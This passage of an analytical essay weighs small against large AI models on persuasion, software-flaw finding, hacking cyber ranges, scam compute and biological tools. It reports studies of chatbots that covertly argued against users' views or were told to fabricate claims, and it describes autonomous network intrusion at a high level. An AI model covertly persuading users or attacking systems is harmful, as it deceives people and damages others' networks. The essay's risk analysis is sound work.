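The falsehoods may be a by-product of saying more rather than the reason people changed their minds. To test this, the team told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information. This did not make the model more persuasive, and may have made it slightly less so. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

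The team also estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who started out opposed. Such a chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Whether an effect of 10 or 15 points is alarming depends partly on how persuasive a skilled person can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several kinds of human persuader. The models beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

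Speed seems to explain much of this advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' pace and length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had practised against them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants could barely tell when their partner was wrong.

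This is better evidence for the information explanation than the 2025 study had, because the same models became less persuasive when they had to say less. But the slowdown also made people enjoy the conversations less and feel less understood. The study tested only frontier models, so it doesn't show whether size matters. Small models can write just as fast, but whether their extra claims would be as convincing still needs testing.

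The models' advantage held when small sums of real money were involved. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 study, around 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, the models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate follow-up after about four and a half months, no effect on donations was detectable.

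### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states used it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, it began to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

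Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. On the 0 to 100 scale used in the UK studies, those shifts are roughly 1 point and 12 points. The covert chatbot shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points.

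Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among users who did encounter it, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Passing mentions gave these users little exposure to the argument. The sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

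The open conversation was thus about ten times as effective as the covert campaign. In the UK experiments, the best commercial model was only about twice as persuasive as an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama. The danger to public opinion may therefore depend less on which model someone uses than on whether they can get people into a long political conversation. That is a matter of access and exposure, which a model's size does not determine.

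The covert experiment probably overstates the danger in some ways. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have fixed views and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. A company that argued more forcefully would also risk being caught, because users rated even this restrained chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment may also understate how persuasive chatbots can be. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, without persuasion training, so nobody has yet tested the reward model's 3-point boost in everyday use. And a shift of 1 percentage point, if real, could still decide a close election when one company's chatbot talks to millions of voters.

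## Finding and exploiting software flaws: small models against the frontier

In the persuasion experiments, a small model with a good scaffold could beat a plain large one. In April 2026 a security company made a similar claim about hacking, in response to Anthropic, which had just restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. The argument centred on two of them. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let an outsider take full control of any machine running a certain file-sharing service. Anthropic said the model had found the flaw and built a working attack without human help. The other, in a related system called OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed through 27 years of review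 and is much harder to spot. If a model small enough to run on a single graphics card can do the same work, restricting a large one offers very little protection, and model size is a poor guide to who could carry out such attacks.

### AISLE's test with small models

Within two days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which builds an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, using whichever models suit each task. AISLE therefore benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model. But Fort published the prompts and the models' full answers, so anyone can check them.

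Fort cut out the piece of FreeBSD code that contained the flaw, added some explanation of where the code's data came from, and asked eight models whether it had a security problem. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The models' results varied much more on the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on a subtle point of arithmetic. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, gave the complete explanation. Kimi K2, a far larger open-weight model, gave part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, labeled the OpenBSD code secure.

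Fort's third test gave more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks dangerous but is harmless as written. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and many other expensive models reported a flaw that wasn't there. Fort describes this as close to inverse scaling, meaning that smaller models do better. That is too strong a conclusion from one snippet, and the pattern isn't consistent even within model families. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three tries and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three, but GPT-OSS-20b passed where the larger GPT-OSS-120b failed. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it.

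The more defensible conclusion is that no model was best at everything. Fort calls this a "jagged" frontier and argues that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", where a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. On this view, a security system's performance depends on the model's intelligence per token, how many tokens a dollar buys, how fast the model generates them, and how much expert knowledge the scaffold contains. Mythos Preview is strong on the first of these. A company with a cheap model can afford to examine every part of a program, which may reveal more flaws than using a more capable model on only selected parts.

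### False alarms on repaired code

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. In response, Fort ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored perfectly on the original code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run on both versions.

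The repaired code differs from the original by a single check, so it was a harder test than ordinary code would be. But even rare false alarms can create a lot of work. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has roughly 35,000 files, so a model that raised a false alarm on 1 percent of them would produce 350 bogus reports to investigate. Fort accepted Brower's criticism and used it as a further argument for the system, which has to filter out such mistakes.

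### Recognising a flaw and searching for one

Critics objected mainly that Fort had given the models the right piece of code. Recognising a flaw in a page of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program, and building a working attack that exploits it is harder still. Fort had acknowledged most of this from the start. The models also often got hints (the OpenBSD prompt directed them to the kind of arithmetic that goes wrong). Fort describes their results as an upper limit on how well they would do in a fully independent search.

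Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the isolation had helped. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were frontier models publicly available at the time: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 80 attempts, the models named the right function as their main finding three times, never with a full explanation. In another 18 attempts, they mentioned it as a lesser or corrected finding.

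When Semgrep gave the models only the function containing the flaw, the three frontier models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in seven out of eight. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 gave the full explanation once and most of it seven times, while Gemini missed the flaw every time. These results don't support Semgrep's headline that no model found either flaw "without extremely revealing hints", unless isolating the function counts as such a hint.

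The whole-file results undermine the popular version of AISLE's claim, that anyone could have run a cheap model on FreeBSD and matched Anthropic's results. They also show that the problem wasn't limited to small models, since frontier models with a plain prompt mostly failed too.

### AISLE's reply

Fort's *System Over Model*, published on 14 April, describes an attempt to search without hints. AISLE wrote a simple scanner that handles each file in a program separately, in three stages. First, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. The model then looks for flaws using the briefing and some worked examples. Finally, it reviews each suspected flaw several times and discards any it judges to be false alarms. It can search the rest of the program during this review.

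AISLE ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines of code, using GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. After ten hours it had flagged hundreds of suspected flaws. The team sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still undecided. All the computation for this and AISLE's other tests that weekend cost under $100.

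This is a real answer to the objection about searching, because nobody told the model where to look. But people and coding assistants did the final sorting, so GPT-5.4-nano didn't do the whole job. And AISLE tested the small open-weight models only on single files that it knew to contain a flaw. Three of those models had also been in the earlier test, which allows a comparison on the FreeBSD flaw:

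| Model | Active parameters | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: repaired code passed | Whole file with scanner: flaw found | Whole file with scanner: repaired code passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3.6 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.1 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

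With the scanner, these models missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms about it. Qwen3 32B, which has by far the most active parameters, did worst. The samples are tiny, though, and a model that finds a flaw half the time will still find it in three runs out of three in one test out of eight. The scanner's record on repaired code also looks better than it would in practice, because AISLE counted only false reports of this flaw and ignored any other false reports in the file.

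The GPT-5.4 results show more directly what a scaffold adds, because both Semgrep and AISLE tested the model on the whole FreeBSD file. It named the right function in two of Semgrep's eight attempts with a plain prompt, and found the flaw in all three attempts with AISLE's scanner. Part of that gap comes from Semgrep's stricter scoring, which credited only the main finding. AISLE had also tuned its prompts to this broad class of error, but such tuning is part of what a scaffold provides.

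Fort also tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE's full product had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it reliably detected only a handful. On one of the easier flaws, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs, while the mini and nano versions each succeeded in one of three. Fort doesn't report that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw either. A cheap model seems to be good enough for some flaws, but stronger models still do better on the harder ones.

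### An outside check

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card. The researcher also teaches a paid course on building such systems. The scan covered about 50 files, the part of the FreeBSD kernel that contains the flaw. At first both models seemed to miss it. GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw in one round of review but not in the other two, and Gemma 4 31B described a safety check that didn't exist.

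Those misses were mostly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the flawed file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs, and GPT-OSS-20b's review kept it in 11 of 14. False alarms were the more persistent problem. Only one of the 30 reports from Gemma's first run described a real defect, and it was a different flaw from the one Gemma had missed.

The researcher then added a stage in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This reduced Gemma's 30 reports to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. The FreeBSD flaw hadn't been on Gemma's list, so clearbluejar tested it separately, and the new stage kept it all five times. Neither model's parameters changed, so the whole improvement came from the scaffold. However, a person chose the 50 files, knowing that the flaw was among them.

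Others have reported similar results with bigger models. Vidoc Security, another security company, argues that publicly available models can reproduce or at least make progress on Mythos Preview's findings in several programs. A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, replicated such findings with commercial models and credits the results to the software that coordinates them.

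AISLE's later record on curl, a data-transfer program on nearly every connected device, is impressive. A scan with Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. AISLE says that by late August 2026 it had found six of the ten confirmed curl flaws then awaiting publication, after systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had reported none. This is good evidence that a specialised system can match a frontier company at finding flaws, but not much evidence about small models, because AISLE's product uses a range of models and the company doesn't disclose their sizes. Nobody has published how much effort each side put in.

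Anthropic's results also depended on a scaffold. Its researchers had the model rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then ran many copies of the model in parallel and checked what the copies reported. Neither company has shown what its model can do without a scaffold, so it is hard to tell how much the model contributed to the search and how much the scaffold did.

### Building a working attack

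Mythos Preview's lead looks largest in exploiting flaws. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to build working attacks from since-repaired flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway to control of the program in 29 more attempts. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and they support its case for restricting access. But because Anthropic repeated the same experiment, a better scaffold probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

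Fort's experiment barely tested this skill. After Fort told them which defences would not get in the way, seven of the smaller models outlined plausible ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. When Fort asked how to overcome a practical obstacle, none of them found the solution Mythos Preview had used. Some suggested alternatives, but AISLE didn't try them, and no model wrote or ran an attack. Fort suspects that access to tools would narrow the gap, which is possible but untested.

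Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, written in June, limits its claim to finding flaws and says outright that AISLE doesn't match Mythos Preview at exploiting them. It argues that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, and that each one they fix is one fewer for attackers to use. That is a fair point about defence, but the ability to exploit flaws matters a great deal for judging danger, since a flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it. Cheap searching still carries some risk, because a skilled criminal could use a cheap model to find flaws and then build the attack by hand, but it helps experts more than novices.

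There is a simple mathematical reason to expect cheap models to do better at searching than at long attacks. Suppose a model has probability p of finding a particular flaw in one run, and someone runs it n times. Suppose also that an attack has k steps, and that the model completes each with probability q. If the runs and steps are independent, then:

$$P_{\text{find}} = 1 - (1-p)^n \qquad\qquad P_{\text{attack}} = q^k$$

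A model that finds a flaw in one run out of three has an 87 percent chance of finding it at least once in five runs. Repeated runs can therefore make up for a model's weakness, provided something can weed out the false alarms that also accumulate. In a long attack, however, every step has to succeed. If an attack has 32 steps, a model that completes each step 90 percent of the time finishes the attack about 3 percent of the time, while one that completes each step 99 percent of the time finishes it 72 percent of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, which reduces this effect, but a modest gain in reliability can still mean that a model that almost always failed now succeeds regularly.

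### How far open-weight models lag

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on both kinds of task. Its 70 narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar program, at levels from novice to expert. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model must break into and move through by itself. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

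AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every difficulty level as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Both were further behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

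AISI puts this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The lag gives defenders time to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. AISI says a joint assessment with its US counterpart in the same month found that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading US closed models.

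The larger deficit on long attacks fits the arithmetic above, but AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and so treats this evidence as weaker. AISI also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

Low prices don't necessarily close that gap. AISI puts the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make around 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step that usually stops it.

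The lag is between open-weight and closed models, not necessarily between small and large ones. Open-weight models can be huge. DeepSeek R1, one of the models in AISLE's first test, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so we can't be sure that the closed model in each of AISI's pairs is the larger one.

### Zero Energy and the Astra models

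Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in April that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A later version became the first to complete both ranges AISI was then using. AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building one, called Zero Energy.

The Zero Energy cyber range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers deliberately left no way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2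 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI also saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was monitoring the network or responding to attacks, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most companies', which left less to get through but also fewer ways in. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

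A second set of tests, on real software and hardware, suggests a large but less absolute jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 percent and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier. On a range that a model either beats or doesn't, a difference of this size can produce an all-or-nothing result.

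OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of any of the three models, so the results link cyber risk to capability, not to size. Even general capability is only a rough guide to that risk, because GPT-6 Astra scored just 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index. OpenAI bases its danger levels on what a model can do. A model reaches the top level, "Critical", if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

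AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get them to do. OpenAI gives the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users and monitors how they use it. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict or monitor its use in this way once people have downloaded it. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

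## Harm from models that need little computing power

Criminals need a frontier model to break into a hardened company network, at least for now, but not to trick an employee into sending money, which they did long before language models existed. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, argues that models small enough for a home computer can already run scams and propaganda on a harmful scale, and that policies aimed at large amounts of compute miss them. Puri counts a model as small if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters.

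Puri first measured how quickly capable models have shrunk, using scores for over 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, averaged across six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. For each date and score, Puri took the models that beat the score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 percent (the best model on the leaderboard had 52), that size fell about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so that year probably ended around then. As with Hooker's leaderboard figures, some of the change may reflect more uploads, but small models clearly improved a lot.

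### What a scam costs to compute

Puri then estimated the computation needed for four kinds of campaign, using a real case to set the scale of each. The first is based on a 2015 fraud in which criminals posing as employees of the networking company Ubiquiti got its staff to transfer over $46 million. Puri assumed that a model would write about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. The disinformation estimate is based on a network of 13,000 bot accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. For deepfakes, Puri used DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and assumed 100,000 images. The fourth case is a phone call in a cloned voice. Speed matters more than total computation in this case, because the software has to transcribe the victim's words, write a reply and speak it within a second or two.

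Puri measured how many operations a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, needs for each piece of text, image or audio, and added them up. Nobody knows exactly how long the messages would be or how large a model they would need, so Puri repeated the sum with many random combinations of message length and model size, then widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions.

The botnet's computing needs are easy to check by hand. In the heaviest version, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. That makes 10 million tokens at about 60 billion operations each, or 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An A100 running at top speed could do this in about half an hour. Reading the prompts would more than double that time, and chips generate text well below their top speed, but the job would still be small. Puri estimates that ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand,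 would provide enough computing power for even the upper estimate for every campaign.

These figures estimate how much computing the campaigns would need. Puri didn't test whether they would work, and concedes that models under 30 billion parameters may not yet be good enough for all of them. The simulation also leaves out some of the hardest parts. For instance, it assumes that the fraudster already controls the company email accounts. The original Ubiquiti criminals took their $46 million without a language model, so the effort of writing emails evidently wasn't holding such people back. A model would let a small gang approach more companies, in better English, but the gang would still have to break into the accounts and get the money out. Eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion failed, which suggests that producing as many tweets as the Brexit botnet doesn't guarantee any influence.

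The evidence that small models make convincing fakes is more direct. In one experiment that Puri cites, people identified faces made by StyleGAN2, a model with under a billion parameters, about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. In another, people detected synthetic voices about 60 percent of the time, and some models that produced such voices have under 10 million parameters. The evidence on scam emails is less direct. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri points out that several open models of around 30 billion parameters now rank above Claude 3.5 in a public vote on chatbot answers, though a higher rank in that vote doesn't necessarily mean a model is better at fraud.

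### Ordinary work that needs as much compute

If such campaigns need so little compute, a government would have to lower its limits to cover them. Puri argues against this by estimating how much compute ordinary businesses and laboratories use. The table shows those estimates alongside the range for the botnet, which comes from multiplying Puri's assumptions together without the extra tenfold margins.

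| Task | Operations (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 staff | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of automated driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| **Brexit-style botnet, 15 to 30 days** | **10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷** |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training one recommendation system | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

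The numbers don't support Puri's conclusion that each of the ordinary tasks takes more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. Only training the recommendation system clearly takes more than the botnet. Protein prediction mostly does, while the call centre and email filter take much less. However, the email filter's low figure seems to come from an error. A thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each receive 10 million tokens, but the study puts the total at 800,000. With the correct total, the filter needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP a day, so in two working weeks it would use as much as a mid-sized botnet.

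This overlap is enough to support the policy argument. The number of operations a computer performs doesn't reveal whether it is filtering fraudulent emails or writing them. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the botnet would also stop a biology lab from predicting protein structures.

Limits on training compute can miss small models. Llama-3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a fourteenth of the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold. A lower threshold would cover future models of that kind, but it wouldn't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Puri therefore favours testing models for dangerous abilities and making likely victims harder to deceive, but admits that both are expensive and that developers could game the tests.

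### From the frontier to a gaming computer

The leaderboard covers only open models, so it can't show how close a home computer comes to the best models overall. Epoch AI measured this by comparing frontier models with open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. The card's 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 40 billion parameters and the model's working memory if each parameter is stored less precisely than usual, in about half a byte.

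On average, the best models of that size matched the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' general index, just over seven months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

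The real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI also allowed for only about 8,000 tokens at a time, while some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (December 2025) repeated the finding and drew the policy conclusion that frontier capabilities were likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". But the underlying data end in August 2025, before the 2026 jumps in hacking ability.

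More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, including many far too large for a gaming card. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index, slightly more than in October 2025, as Mantell and Stewart note. In hacking skills, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Models that fit on a gaming card are a subset of these, so their gap on the same tests can't be smaller and is probably larger.

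### Why new dangers usually start with large models

Small models do not necessarily catch up for good. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model than before, which helps the richest developers too. Meanwhile, the largest companies were using the same advances, and bigger budgets, to build systems nobody had built before.

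A simple formula gives the delay. Suppose a leading developer can just afford to train a model with some new ability, a smaller developer has 1/R of the leader's budget, and the cost of that ability falls by a factor of g each year. If the smaller budget stays the same, the smaller developer can afford the model after t years:

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

If g is 6, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget can match the leader's current abilities in just under four years. By then the leader will probably have newer abilities that the smaller developer still can't afford. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most, and see the delay as time for governments and companies to prepare. The hacking results fit this view, since Mythos Preview and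 the Astra models came from two of the richest developers.

A scammer doesn't have to wait four years, because he doesn't have to train a model himself. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that when a large developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone else can use the model without investing in training. This is one reason the lag on a gaming card is months rather than years. Renting a closed model also gets cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. However, a company that rents out a model can at least watch for abuse and close accounts.

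The largest developers' advantage also shrinks when a task has a ceiling, a point past which a better model helps little. Deception by fake images seems to be reaching one. Epoch AI found that US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time. Once people are just guessing, a model with ten times the compute can't fool them much more often, and smaller models have time to catch up. Routine scams may have a similar ceiling, since a scam email only has to read like a normal message from the boss. No such ceiling is apparent for hacking well-defended networks, so the largest developers' lead matters much more there.

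### Small models built for chemistry and biology

Pilz and colleagues make an exception for specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They put its training compute at about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. These models can't do general tasks like writing an email, but they may be far better than a chatbot within their narrow subject, so a dangerous ability could appear first in one of them.

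The best-known warning came from drug discovery. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (March 2022) announced a paper co-written by its researcher Filippa Lentzos. The team took a model that helps chemists design medicines and changed its goal so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours of computation, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. But nobody made or tested any of the molecules, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of AI in cancer drug design, points out, so the result shows how easily someone could redirect such a model, not how toxic its new suggestions were. Anyone who wanted to use one as a poison would still need to obtain the materials and make the substance without being killed by it.

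Epoch AI's survey of biological models, commissioned by Sentinel Bio, supports treating them separately from chatbots. It catalogued 1,196 models released since September 2024, most with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Where figures were available, training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest of these training runs used a tenth of the EU's threshold and roughly a thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities that someone could misuse.

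Size still matters somewhat within biology. The top protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences much as chatbots are trained on text, use about ten times the training compute of the top specialised protein models, according to Epoch AI. But the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on some tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be, though fine-tuning might close the gap.

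RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced biological tools for possible misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red" (high concern) and another 15 as "Amber" (needs a closer look), so about half raised some concern. These ratings are experts' judgements of what the tools could contribute to, and they don't mean that anyone has used the tools to cause harm.

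Few of the smaller models have safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95 percent of frontier language models but in only 1.4 percent of the other biological models. Most of these other models pose little danger and may not need safeguards. But universities build most of them and usually publish the code, so if one turns out to be dangerous, it will often already be public.

Being able to design something on a computer also doesn't give a person the skill to make it. NTI describes three recent studies of whether language models help beginners with biology. One randomised trial found no statistically significant benefit for hands-on laboratory work, but it used models from around mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. In another study, the group with a language model completed more of its laboratory tasks, but there were too few participants to rule out chance. The third found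 a large benefit for work done entirely on a computer.

Small and large models may be most dangerous when used together. A specialised tool typically has no chat window, and its user has to know which tool suits the problem, prepare the data and interpret the output. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose agents could take over much of this work. The forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, distinguishes the danger that agents let less skilled people use existing tools from the danger that they help experts achieve things they otherwise couldn't. In both cases a small model provides the narrow ability and a large one the general skill, so testing each alone could miss the danger, and the size of either is a poor guide to what they can do together.

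### Frequent harm and catastrophic harm

People who disagree about whether small or large models are more dangerous often have different harms in mind. Some harms are moderate but frequent, such as scams that may take the savings of thousands of families in a year. Others are catastrophic single events, such as an engineered epidemic, which may never happen but could kill thousands of people or more.

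Comparing the harm from small and large models requires weighing rare disasters as well as counting incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million scams a year, each costing $3,000, for a total of $3 billion. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion a year, even though it almost never happens. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected cost is $1 billion, which is less than the cost of the scams. Small models could therefore account for almost every recorded incident while large models account for most of the expected harm, or very little of it, depending on a probability that nobody knows well.

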